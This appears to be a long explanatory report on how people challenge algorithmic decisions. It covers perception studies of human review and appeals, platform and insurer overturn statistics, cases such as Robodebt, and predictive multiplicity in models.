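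Participants in Lyons and colleagues' 2022 study also rated a review that accepted new information as fairer than the alternatives, and said it gave them a voice. Yurrita and colleagues found neither effect a year later. They suggest that the fairness results differ because Lyons and colleagues showed each person several kinds of review, which makes the contrasts easy to see, whereas each reader of Kim's story saw only one. The 2022 finding about voice came from what people wrote in their own words, and the 2023 finding came from ratings of direct statements about voice. Both could be right, because people may value a review for giving them more voice than the alternatives and still think it gives them too little.

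Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023), in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, propose that people want control over the review process because it improves their chance of a favourable result, and that they prefer a human reviewer because they expect a person to be easier to influence than a program. In an online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This is a correlation, so other traits could explain it. Participants also valued interaction with the reviewer because it let them exert influence and made sure the reviewer understood them.

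*A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), an earlier qualitative study in four countries, found that people saw algorithmic decisions as less flexible and less compassionate. A flexible human reviewer can help an applicant by considering a job contract that the bank never asked about. But the applicant who scored 0.05 would also like a persuadable reviewer, and needs one more. If people prefer human reviewers partly because they are easier to sway, the preference partly reflects people's hopes of winning and is only weak evidence that human reviews are more accurate.

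In their comments on Kim's story, 47 of the 267 readers wanted a chance to discuss or negotiate the result with a person, while 39 thought an algorithm would help remove human bias. Another 47 pointed out that a process without people could be quick, letting Kim look for a loan elsewhere. Speed can matter more than quality, because a careful review that takes three months is not much use to someone whose seller has by then found another buyer.

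### Where in the process should a person be?

The employee's checks did not affect fairness ratings in the loan experiment, even though 75 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version included the checks. This may be because the employee saw only cases in which the system's confidence was low, so the bank could refuse an applicant without anyone reviewing the application. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people think of a decision-maker as either human or not human, and that they still count a process as not human if the algorithm goes first.

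*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that gave the human decision-maker a larger role. It used a system that Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals. The 223 participants read either that an AI system would assess a reported property and the owner would then get a warning letter, or that the system would only flag the property and a civil servant would decide whether to send the letter. The researchers also varied whether the system calculated a probability or applied rules, and whether it used public registers or camera footage.

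This time, having a person decide made a large difference. Whether a civil servant made the decision explained about 32% of the variation in ratings of the decision-maker's ability, 18% for benevolence and 24% for integrity, though the researchers had not planned the integrity test in advance. People also rated overall fairness 1.25 points higher on the seven-point scale when a civil servant decided. Even then, they did not see the city as kind. The average benevolence rating was −0.49 with a civil servant and −1.68 without one, on a scale from −3 to 3.

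The researchers think the person's role explains much of the contrast with their earlier result, since the civil servant used the system's output as advice and made every final decision, while the bank employee only supervised. The studies also differ in setting and in what they measured first. The researchers' statistics suggest that people found a human decision-maker fairer because they considered the human to have more ability and integrity, but that is harder to establish. Taken alone, ability accounts for 1.40 points of the difference in fairness and integrity for 1.23. The total difference is 1.25 points, so each accounts for roughly all of it, and they can't be separate causes that add up. People who approved of the process may simply have rated it highly on everything.

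In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) compared human involvement with appeals directly. They asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make eight choices, each between two hiring systems that might evaluate them. The systems' features, including the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, varied independently.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that people choose it, in percentage points |
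|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a person decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| A person reviews the case after a rejection (appeal) | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
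| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

People therefore cared more about having a person involved in the original decision than about being able to appeal to one afterwards. But human involvement did not come with a delay in this experiment, and the 2022 results suggest that people would accept less human involvement for a faster answer.

The third row shows the strangest result. People valued having AI screen applicants before a person decides nearly as much as having a person make every decision. Yet an applicant whom the AI rejects never reaches that person, so for her the system is no different from AI deciding alone. People may have imagined themselves passing the screening, or they may have responded mainly to the words "human decides". If the wording explains the result, an employer could gain much of the approval that comes with human judgement while letting software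 issue most of the rejections.

### What people ask for when they plan a challenge

Ratings can only cover the features that researchers thought to include. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, mostly in the Netherlands and Spain. Each received a mock letter from their city saying it had found that their home was an illegal holiday rental. The Amsterdam version mentioned a possible penalty of up to €21,750, gave six weeks to object by telephone, and said where to read about the AI system. The researchers asked participants what they would contest, how they would do it, and what they would need to know.

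The answers fell into three groups. People wanted help understanding the decision, including conversations with officials and outside advisers. They wanted support in objecting, both from the city and from others in the same position. They also wanted to know who was responsible for what inside the administration, and to have those people held accountable. An appeals desk that takes one person's call meets only a small part of these needs. The wish for support in objecting resembles the argument for collective challenges, but here it comes from the people who would have to appeal.

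Interviews are good at revealing needs that a questionnaire would miss, but less good at showing how much each one matters. In the interviews that preceded the 2025 experiment, 20 of 21 people judged a decision-maker's integrity partly by whether it used rules or probabilities. In the experiment, varying this by itself had no detectable effect on judgments of integrity. The requests for support and accountability have not been tested in a comparable way.

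### Do people value appeals because they correct mistakes?

Wang and colleagues varied the error rate and the appeal separately, and found that people valued an appeal almost the same whether the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants or 30%. Any change was within 3 percentage points in either direction, even though an appeal that corrects mistakes should be worth more when there are more mistakes to correct. The result was the same for the option of a human evaluation from the start. The value people placed on the bias audit was also stable, within 5 points.

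Rough arithmetic shows how surprising this is. Cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points made people 28.5 points more likely to choose a system, or about 1.4 points for each point of error. Suppose every wrongly rejected applicant appeals and the reviewer overturns half of those rejections. The appeal then cuts the error rate from 30% to 15% in a bad system, which should add about 21 points, and from 10% to 5% in a better one, which should add about 7. The gap should be 14 points, but the experiment almost rules out a gap above 3. To fit the data, people would have to expect appeals to overturn only about one in ten wrongful rejections. At a 20% error rate, that would explain about 3 of the 15.6 points that an appeal added.

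Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, for instance because it treats them with respect. But there are other possible explanations. Participants were not told how well the review worked, and they may have assumed that an employer with a careless system would run careless reviews. They may also have considered each desirable feature separately, without thinking about how one affects another. And if Lyons and colleagues are right that people want a reviewer they can influence, applicants would welcome a second chance whatever the error rate, and whether or not the first rejection was a mistake.

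### From "people find it fairer" to "it is more accountable"

The experiments with Kim and with the job seekers didn't tell participants how often appeals succeed, so participants in either one could have given good ratings to an appeal that comforted people without correcting any errors. Suppose two banks both have software that lists repaid loans as open. The first offers every refused applicant a phone call with a courteous officer, who listens, takes notes and always confirms the refusal. The second corrects all the files overnight and approves everyone who now clears the cut-off, but doesn't let anyone speak to a person. The first bank's appeal would probably get better ratings if the description left out how the calls end.

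The second bank corrects its errors, but it isn't accountable in Bovens's sense either. An appeal can seem fair, correct errors or provide accountability without doing the other two. The seven questions about procedural fairness cover voice, influence, consistency, bias, accuracy, correction and ethics, but not whether the bank must answer to anybody. Vaccaro and colleagues did ask about accountability, but users can report only an impression of it because they can't see what happens to the company afterwards.

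Older research suggests that people can be content with a hearing that changes nothing. Wang and colleagues cite work from 1990 by the psychologist Allan Lind and colleagues, who found that a chance to speak raised people's sense of fairness even when it came too late to affect the decision. Speaking before the decision raised it further, so people also cared about having influence. An organisation that designs its appeals to maximise satisfaction could therefore take the easy option of listening better without changing its decisions.

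Perceptions still matter to accountability, because most appeals begin only when somebody complains. If refused applicants think the process is a sham, they won't send in their receipts, and the bank won't learn about the fault in its software. But an applicant who feels that the officer took her seriously may not go on to the ombudsman, even if the officer was wrong. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how good the internal review is, and the ratings don't measure that.

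Yurrita and colleagues mention a better target from earlier work, *appropriate* fairness perceptions, which are high when a system really is fair. An experiment could test for this by varying how many wrongful refusals an appeal reverses, telling participants the number or letting them find out, and checking whether their fairness ratings change with it. If the ratings did not change, as the value of an appeal did not when the error rate rose, they would be a poor guide for designing appeals.

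*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that being able to contest a decision adds to legitimacy only if the second look is "more than theatrical". Its practical test is whether a person can see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense by the organisation's declared standards. The refused applicant can judge some of this herself, such as whether the letter told her how to appeal and how long the bank took to reply. She can't tell from one reply, however polite, whether the reviewer was impartial. To judge that, someone would have to see how the bank decided many other appeals, including those of people with evidence as good as hers.

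## What happens when people appeal real decisions?

Online platforms in the European Union and many American health insurers must report how many appeals they receive and how those appeals end. The usual summary is the *overturn rate*, the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. This rate ranges from under 10% to over 90% in recent reports, and it is easy to misread.

### Online platforms in the European Union

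In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms that made them, and the platforms reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard added up the largest platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a post on a personal blog, and found that the platforms reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, or 39%. YouTube reversed its decisions in 9.6% of complaints, TikTok in 46.2% and the online shop Shein in 93.5%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints and did not disclose the outcome of any of them.

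It is hard to tell how many of the original decisions were automated. Systems working without human control now make half of all moderation decisions, according to heise online's *50 million times right*, but platforms label their decisions inconsistently. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the records that eight platforms sent to a public EU database in the second half of 2025 with the summary reports they published. TikTok labelled 91% of its records as fully automated. X labelled almost none as automated, although it dated nearly every decision to the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their summaries but labelled no records as fully automated.

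TikTok publishes the most usable figures. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. In the second half of 2025, the share was 93.8%, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*.

That accuracy figure is hard to reconcile with the number of successful appeals. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, so software alone removed roughly 105 million, and an error rate of 2.4% would make 2.5 million of those removals wrong. Yet Maynard's figures imply that TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints in the same six months. Some of those complaints may have concerned suspended accounts or other restrictions. Reviewers may also reverse many correct decisions, or the staff who check the software may accept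 removals that the staff who handle complaints would reverse. The published numbers aren't enough to explain the gap, because they don't separate reversals of automated decisions from reversals of human ones.

Few users take a dispute to one of the independent bodies that the Act provides for. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided, and finds that 85.5% of those with a result went against the platform. Many of these results may have been reached without anyone reviewing the content. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the independent bodies, made 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. Users won 88% of the time if defaults are counted. When the centre's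 staff could look at the content, users won 59% of the time, and people trying to restore their own posts won 52%.

Winning by default may not change anything, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platforms and the centre still isn't consistently told whether they comply. People who had lost whole accounts did worst. They submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes, but by the end of March 2026 the centre had received enough material to review fewer than 150 of them.

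### Health insurance in the United States

American health insurers can refuse payment either by denying a claim after treatment or by refusing *prior authorisation*, the approval that many plans require beforehand.

In *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), the health policy organisation KFF analyses federal data on plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and patients appealed roughly 263,000 of those denials, or 0.3%. Insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials and reversed the rest, which amounts to about one in 900 of all denials.

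KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) examines the private plans that cover more than half of the people in Medicare, the US public scheme for older and disabled people. In 2024, the insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials. Among large insurers, the overturn rate ranged from 51% to 95.5%.

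The 81% overturn rate may include denials that were reasonable given what the insurer had at the time. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked a document that the appeal then supplied. The patient's treatment is late whether the insurer misjudged the case or lacked a document. Missing documents may also explain part of the gap between the two kinds of denial. A doctor's note can complete a request, but it can't make a plan pay for a service that it excludes, and exclusions account for 13% of the reasons that marketplace insurers give. Overturn rates have also risen in New York, where reviewers reversed 38% of appealed denials in 2019 and almost 53% in 2025, according to a study in the medical journal *JAMA* reported by Healthcare Dive.

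None of these figures shows how many denials were automated. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) summarises the nearest substitute, a survey of 93 insurers by regulators in 16 states. Of the 76 companies selling individual plans, 52 listed AI as a way to approve prior authorisation requests and 9 listed it as a way to deny them. These counts don't show what share of decisions involved AI. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (KLRD, 2026), a briefing for Kansas legislators, makes clear that they also include companies that were only exploring the idea. In addition, a company that uses AI only to approve requests can truthfully say that a person makes every denial, even if that person simply denies whatever the software didn't approve.

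The federal government collects the marketplace data every year. So far, KFF notes, it has not used them to oversee insurers.

### How to read an overturn rate

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loan applicants. In 1,000 of these cases it was wrong by its own standard. Some people in each group appeal:

| | Wrongly refused | Rightly refused | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
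| Appeal | 100 | 180 | 280 |
| Win the appeal | 70 | 9 | 79 |
| Still refused | 930 | 8,991 | 9,921 |

The overturn rate is 79/280, or 28%, but only 10% of all the bank's refusals are wrong. The overturn rate is higher because people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal, at 10% against 2% of the others. The appeals process corrects 70 of the 100 mistakes that reach it, but 930 mistakes still stand, 900 of them because nobody appealed.

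The share of errors that an appeals process corrects is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, multiplied by the share of those whom reviewers put right:

$0.10 \times 0.70 = 0.07$

You can't work out either of these numbers from the overturn rate. A second bank might wrongly refuse only 100 people out of 10,000, all of whom appeal. If everything else is the same, it would also receive 280 appeals, reverse 79 and report an overturn rate of 28%, but it would leave 30 errors standing instead of 930. A third bank might make 1,000 errors and get the same 280 appeals as the first, but its reviewers choose at random which 79 refusals to reverse. On average, 28 of the wrongly refused and 51 of the rightly refused would win, and this bank would also report 28%.

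A rate can also fall without anything getting worse. If the first bank added an appeal button to its app and another 720 people who had been rightly refused appealed, the rate would drop from 28% to 11.5%, even with reviewers making the same proportion of mistakes. YouTube's 9.6% could therefore reflect good moderation, harsh reviewers or many appeals that had no merit.

Finding the 900 hidden errors requires checking refusals that nobody appealed. A random sample of 500 would contain about 46 wrong ones, enough to show that the problem is large. None of the figures from platforms or insurers includes such a sample, which matters most where few people appeal. About 3.6 million of the Medicare Advantage denials went unchallenged. If one in ten of those was wrong, about 360,000 errors went uncorrected, nearly as many as the denials that insurers reversed.

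### Who does not appeal

If the first bank's reviewers never made a mistake, the appeals process would correct 100 errors instead of 70. If twice as many wrongly refused people appealed, it would correct 140 with the same reviewers. So it matters a great deal why people don't appeal.

Some people don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. People with marketplace plans were among the least likely to know.

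Others don't know what they would be arguing against. For *Censored, Suspended, Shadowbanned* (2018), Sarah Myers West surveyed social media users whose posts or accounts had been taken down by platforms. Many had received no clear explanation and came up with their own, such as political bias at the company. Someone who believes the company is biased has little reason to expect a fairer answer from it on appeal. West recruited people through a website that collected complaints about takedowns, so the survey probably missed those who didn't care enough to complain.

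Knowing the reason for a decision is often not enough to challenge it. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins* describes interviews with 44 people involved in housing assistance in the urban north-east of the United States and in rural south India, including applicants, programme staff, and intermediaries such as lawyers, social workers and charity workers. Applicants who had received an explanation still feared challenging officials and lacked legal knowledge. These obstacles existed even though no algorithm had made the denials, so a better explanation of a model wouldn't remove them.

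People got through the process with the help of *accompaniment*, the physician and anthropologist Paul Farmer's term for open-ended support in dealing with an inaccessible system. Intermediaries helped applicants feel safe enough to object, prepared their appeals, and pressed officials for an answer. In India, charity workers went door to door, but in the American cities many applicants didn't know whom to call. The researchers suggest that agencies ask applicants whether they want to be connected with someone, instead of just printing a telephone number on the letter.

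Even professional help, which refused loan applicants usually don't have, can fall short. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who have a right to one but can't afford it. Their clients face evidence from software that matches faces, locates gunshots or interprets mixed DNA samples. The defenders struggled to learn how developers had tested a tool and how the police had used it. They depended on outside experts, who were scarce and often too expensive for their offices. Many also had little time. Jin and Salehi cite a survey in which almost three-quarters of county defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload, and a report that some lawyers in New Orleans had had about seven minutes per client.

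Organisations can also make appeals harder. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users challenge moderation decisions effectively, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The Digital Services Act also lets platforms suspend people who keep sending plainly unfounded complaints. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, about 1.5 million of them by YouTube. Spam could account for most of these, but the risk of suspension might also deter a user with one good complaint and several bad ones.

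### Do reviewers correct errors?

The 70% in the example is an assumption. The real number can't be found in official statistics, because they record what reviewers decided and not whether they were right. The best available evidence comes from studies in which people checked a machine's output and the researchers knew the correct answer.

Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published one such experiment, with 27 radiologists, in *Radiology* in 2023. The radiologists examined mammograms and graded them after seeing a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct grade 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

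A study of real decisions is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-protection hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the software show wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that the staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. The staff had also heard what the caller said, which the score didn't take into account. The radiologists had no extra information like this to compare with the suggestion.

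If that is the reason for the difference, an appeal works best when it gives the reviewer new information. An officer who sees the score of 0.58 and has only the loan applicant's original file will probably agree with the model, but the receipt for the car loan would give the officer a reason to disagree. Hiding the score until the officer has formed a view would reduce its influence, but would also withhold information that is usually accurate.

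Reviewers may also defer to the machine because they think it is more objective than a person. Jin and Salehi's interviewees said that judges and jurors tended to accept forensic software uncritically, which made its reliability hard to dispute even with an expert present. Human reviewers also bring problems unrelated to machines. In the housing study, some applicants couldn't speak in a way officials found convincing, and in India officials sometimes ignored applicants. People may want a human reviewer because they hope to persuade one, but some have a better chance of doing so than others.

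Reviewers also need enough time to consider each case. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 that over two months, doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests flagged by software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, and these were original denials rather than appeals, but 1.2 seconds is too short to weigh a medical file. TikTok had about 3,700 moderators for the EU in late 2025 and received 15.4 million complaints in six months. If the same staff handle both moderation and complaints, each person has a little over 30 complaints per working day on top of ordinary moderation. That may leave enough time to review a ten-second video, but probably not a suspended account with years of posts. According to KPMG, complaint handling was among the duties for which platforms received the most negative opinions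 from outside auditors in 2024 and 2025.

An organisation short of reviewers may want software to handle the appeals too. Whether that would correct an error depends on its cause. Rerunning the bank's model on a corrected file would fix the applicant's refusal in seconds. If the file stayed the same, the model would return 0.58 again, and a second model trained on the same loan records would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Platforms in the EU are not allowed to leave complaints to software alone. KFF notes that AI tools may also help patients and doctors to appeal. Many of the people who now give up could then appeal, but the same reviewers could also have to read a large number of weak claims.

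### How organisations resist

A successful appeal may leave the system unchanged, and some organisations seem to concede individual cases for that reason. Several of Jin and Salehi's interviewees had seen prosecutors or software companies withdraw evidence once a judge allowed the defence to examine the tool properly. This helps the defendant, but the software is then used in the next case without having been properly examined.

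Pi and colleagues found the same tactic among their 43 disputes over AI. Arkansas officials combined it with others when defending an algorithm that set hours of home care for disabled people. They called the algorithm "much more objective" than human assessors. Although nearly half of the people had their hours cut substantially, officials pointed out that some had gained hours. They also argued that people had to go through the state's own appeals before suing, but the court rejected this. The state then made exceptions and paid money back to individuals while resisting an audit of the system. It gave up the algorithm only after lawsuits and a public outcry.

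In a second dispute, Idaho cut disabled people's care budgets with a formula and refused to reveal it, saying it was a trade secret. The people affected stopped trying to show that the formula was wrong and argued instead that the state had given them no real chance to contest the cuts. This worked, and in 2017 they secured a court-ordered replacement. In 2026, fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully put it in place.

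Other organisations backed down within months. In 2020 the British government dropped an algorithm that had graded school leavers whose exams it had cancelled, and Stanford University withdrew one that had put few of its junior doctors near the front of the queue for COVID-19 vaccines. In both cases the harm was obvious and clearly came from one institution, which had an easy alternative (teachers' own grades, in the British case). Pi and colleagues conclude that such conditions can't replace one another, so a strong campaign, for instance, won't make up for a lack of enforceable law. Forty-three well-publicised disputes are too few to establish such a rule, but the Idaho case fits it. The plaintiffs had a legal victory and a coalition behind them, but no way to make the state do what it had agreed to.

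### Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, survived its defeats at the tribunal partly because those rulings were not public.

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. From 2015, if someone didn't explain a gap between her declared earnings and the tax office's annual total, the government's software divided that total by 26 and counted the result as her income in every fortnight. If a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other half, her annual income of 26,000 dollars would average 1,000 dollars a fortnight. The software would treat that 1,000 dollars as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work, and the government would demand repayment. She could disprove the debt with payslips if she still had them years later.

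The averaging was unlawful because an annual total doesn't show what anyone earned in a given fortnight. A royal commission that reported in July 2023 found that lawyers in the social services department had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began.

In 2017 the law professor Terry Carney, a member of the administrative tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. But the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The government could have challenged the rulings at a higher level, where decisions were public, but it didn't. The department kept sending notices to people who had no way of learning that a tribunal had rejected its method.

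The government found it harder to limit the effect of court challenges. Early in 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of a public legal aid body, and the government dropped the debt before the court could rule on the method. The same lawyers brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis, and it stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. A class action for other people with such debts began that month.

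In 2020 the government promised to refund 721 million Australian dollars. The Federal Court approved a settlement of the class action in June 2021 and put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

The government made its crucial concession in Amato's individual case, so success did not depend only on people acting collectively. Unlike the tribunal appeals, her case took place in public, in a court whose ruling would have applied to everyone else with the same kind of debt. Her lawyers were also looking for a case to test the whole scheme, and they brought another one when the government settled the first.

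## How uncertain is a single decision?

Robodebt's averaging was plainly wrong, but a refusal based on a score of 0.58 is harder to judge. Even if the file is correct and the bank followed its own rule, the applicant might have repaid, and 0.58 might be a poor estimate of her chance of repaying.

### Chance and ignorance

Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical files, and 58 of them would repay. One will lose her job next year and another will have an accident, but nothing in the files distinguishes them from the rest. Even a perfect model with unlimited training data would give all 100 the same score. Researchers call this remaining uncertainty about who will repay *aleatoric*.

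*Epistemic* uncertainty is about whether 0.58 is the right number. The bank estimated it from a limited set of past borrowers, perhaps only a dozen of whom had files like hers, and its developers made many choices. With more data or different choices, the estimate might have been 0.52 or 0.64.

The share of uncertainty that counts as chance depends on what the bank records. In the earlier example, a signed contract for a permanent job raised an applicant's probability of repaying from 0.58 to 0.80. If the bank doesn't ask about contracts, that difference looks like chance. When people say that no model could remove some of the uncertainty, they mean that no model could do so using the same information.

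### What calibration promises

A model is *calibrated* if its scores match how often people repay. For example, about 58% of the people who score 0.58 repay. In symbols, $P(Y=1 \mid \hat{p}=s) = s$ for every score $s$. A bank can check this by grouping past borrowers with similar scores and counting how many repaid. It can't easily check the scores below its cut-off, because it didn't lend to those people.

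Even perfect calibration only describes groups. The applicant will either repay or default, and neither result would show that 0.58 was wrong. The score can also be wrong as a probability for her. Suppose half the people who score 0.58 really have a 0.50 probability of repaying and the other half 0.66. Overall, 58% repay, so the model is calibrated, yet the bank refuses everyone in the second half even though they meet its standard. A model that gave every applicant the average repayment rate would also be calibrated, but it would be useless for telling applicants apart.

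Two calibrated models can also contradict each other. Suppose a bank has 400 applicants, 100 in each cell of this table, which gives the number who would repay:

| | Long time in current job | Short time in current job |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 78 | 62 |
| Low income | 62 | 42 |

A model that uses only income scores people with a high income at 0.70 and everyone else at 0.52. A model that uses only time in the job scores people with a long time in the job at 0.70 and everyone else at 0.52. Both are calibrated, and at a cut-off of 0.60 each makes 164 wrong decisions. But someone with a low income and a long time in the job scores 0.52 on the first model and 0.70 on the second. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, make the general point that you can't tell from a model's calibration whether the other models a developer might have trained would agree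 with it.

### Building a set of equally good models

*Predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally good models give the same person different decisions. The statistician Leo Breiman pointed out in 2001 that many models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019) proposed ways to count the conflicting predictions that such models make.

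To find out whether an applicant is affected, somebody has to build the models that the bank could have used. Freiesleben and colleagues divide a developer's choices into three kinds. Some are intentional, such as a type of model that suits what the bank knows about lending. Some are conventional, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model. Others are arbitrary, such as the random seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. The bank keeps its training data and minimum accuracy fixed and draws a combination of reasonable choices at random. It trains a model with those choices and discards it if it falls below the minimum accuracy on data held back for testing. It repeats this until it has, say, 20 models, then runs the applicant's file through all of them.

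Marx and colleagues define the set by performance alone, including every model of a given type whose error rate is within a chosen distance of the best one's. Freiesleben and colleagues prefer models that come out of the same selection process, because a model can fit the data and still conflict with what the developers know. They also want the bank to build the set without regard to the applicant's file, so that it can't choose only models that would lead to a refusal.

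The training data can vary as well. Cooper and colleagues trained 100 models on data about reoffending, each using a new training set drawn at random from the original one, a technique called bootstrapping. All the models made the same prediction for one person, but they split evenly on another. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) reports that varying the data along with the settings reveals more people who receive conflicting predictions.

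### A lower bound on the chance of error

Suppose 13 of the 20 models refuse the applicant and 7 approve her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong decision about her is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares:

$P(\hat{d}(x) \neq d(x)) \geq \min\{P(\hat{d}(x)=1),\ P(\hat{d}(x)=0)\}$

Here $\hat{d}(x)$ is the decision of a model drawn at random from those the bank could have built, and $d(x)$ is the epistemically correct decision, the one her real features warrant at the bank's cut-off. The estimate of the right-hand side from the 20 models is 0.35, the smaller of 13/20 and 7/20.

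Her features and the cut-off determine the correct decision, even though nobody knows what it is. If the correct decision is to approve her, the 65% of models that refuse her are wrong, and if it is to refuse her, the 35% that approve her are wrong. So at least 35% of the models are wrong either way.

An estimate from only a few models tends to be too low. If the models the bank could have built were split exactly in half, the true bound would be 0.50. But a sample of 20 rarely splits 10 to 10, and any other split gives a smaller number, so the average estimate would be about 0.41. A single estimate is also noisy, and another 20 models could easily have given the applicant 0.25 or 0.45.

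The theorem's 0.35 applies to a model that the bank has yet to draw, so it is not the chance that her refusal was wrong. If the correct decision is to refuse her, the 7 models that would have approved her are mistaken, and the refusal she received was right. Putting a probability on the refusal itself requires a further assumption, for instance that the 20 models are a fair sample of what the truth might be. Under that assumption, the chance that the refusal was wrong is also 0.35, but this figure depends on the assumption and not on the proof. The bound measures how reliably the bank's way of choosing models handles her file, not her merits as a borrower. It also assumes that the bank has no good reason to think its own model is better than the others.

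The same split can arise from 20 scores that all lie between 0.57 and 0.63 or from scores that range from 0.30 to 0.90. Freiesleben and colleagues associate scores bunched around the cut-off with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and widely spread scores with epistemic uncertainty. Associating bunched scores with chance works for a cut-off near 0.50, where the outcome is closest to a coin toss, but less well for a cautious lender with a cut-off of 0.95. Scores between 0.94 and 0.96 would then split the models while leaving little doubt that the person would repay.

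A bank that reported only the 0.35 would hide this difference. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) therefore measures the range of scores that competing models give one person, as well as counting conflicts. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, cite a finding that risk scores varied by more than 10% for 82% to 100% of the people in three datasets.

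### When all the models agree

A decision can be wrong even when the bound is zero. If the applicant's file still lists the car loan she has repaid, all 20 models will use the same false entry, and all 20 may refuse her. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the data about her are correct. The models also learned from records of the same past borrowers. If those records misrepresent people like her, the models may all have learned the same mistake.

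A recent study of prisoners gives an idea of how often models can all make the same mistake. Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess how likely people are to return to prison. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built 78 alternative models of similar quality. In one test, they predicted that a person would return only if all 78 models did. They still predicted a return for 27.8% of the people who stayed out of prison for five years, roughly 370 of those released in 2019. Some of these people may really have been at high risk and happened not to reoffend, so these cases may not all be faults in the models. But checking for disagreement among the models would not have identified any of them.

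### How common is disagreement?

Most measurements use data on American defendants whom courts assessed with COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica published the data in 2016. The researchers train their own models on these records, so their results don't describe COMPAS itself.

Marx and colleagues studied linear models, which add up weighted facts about a person. They began with the most accurate one, which was wrong about 32.7% of the people in its training data. For each person, they searched for the most accurate linear model that reversed the prediction. They counted the person as affected if that model's error rate was within one percentage point of the best model's. They call the share of people affected *ambiguity*, and it was 44%. In one case, two models with the same error rates in training and testing made opposite predictions about one person but the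 same predictions about nearly everyone else.

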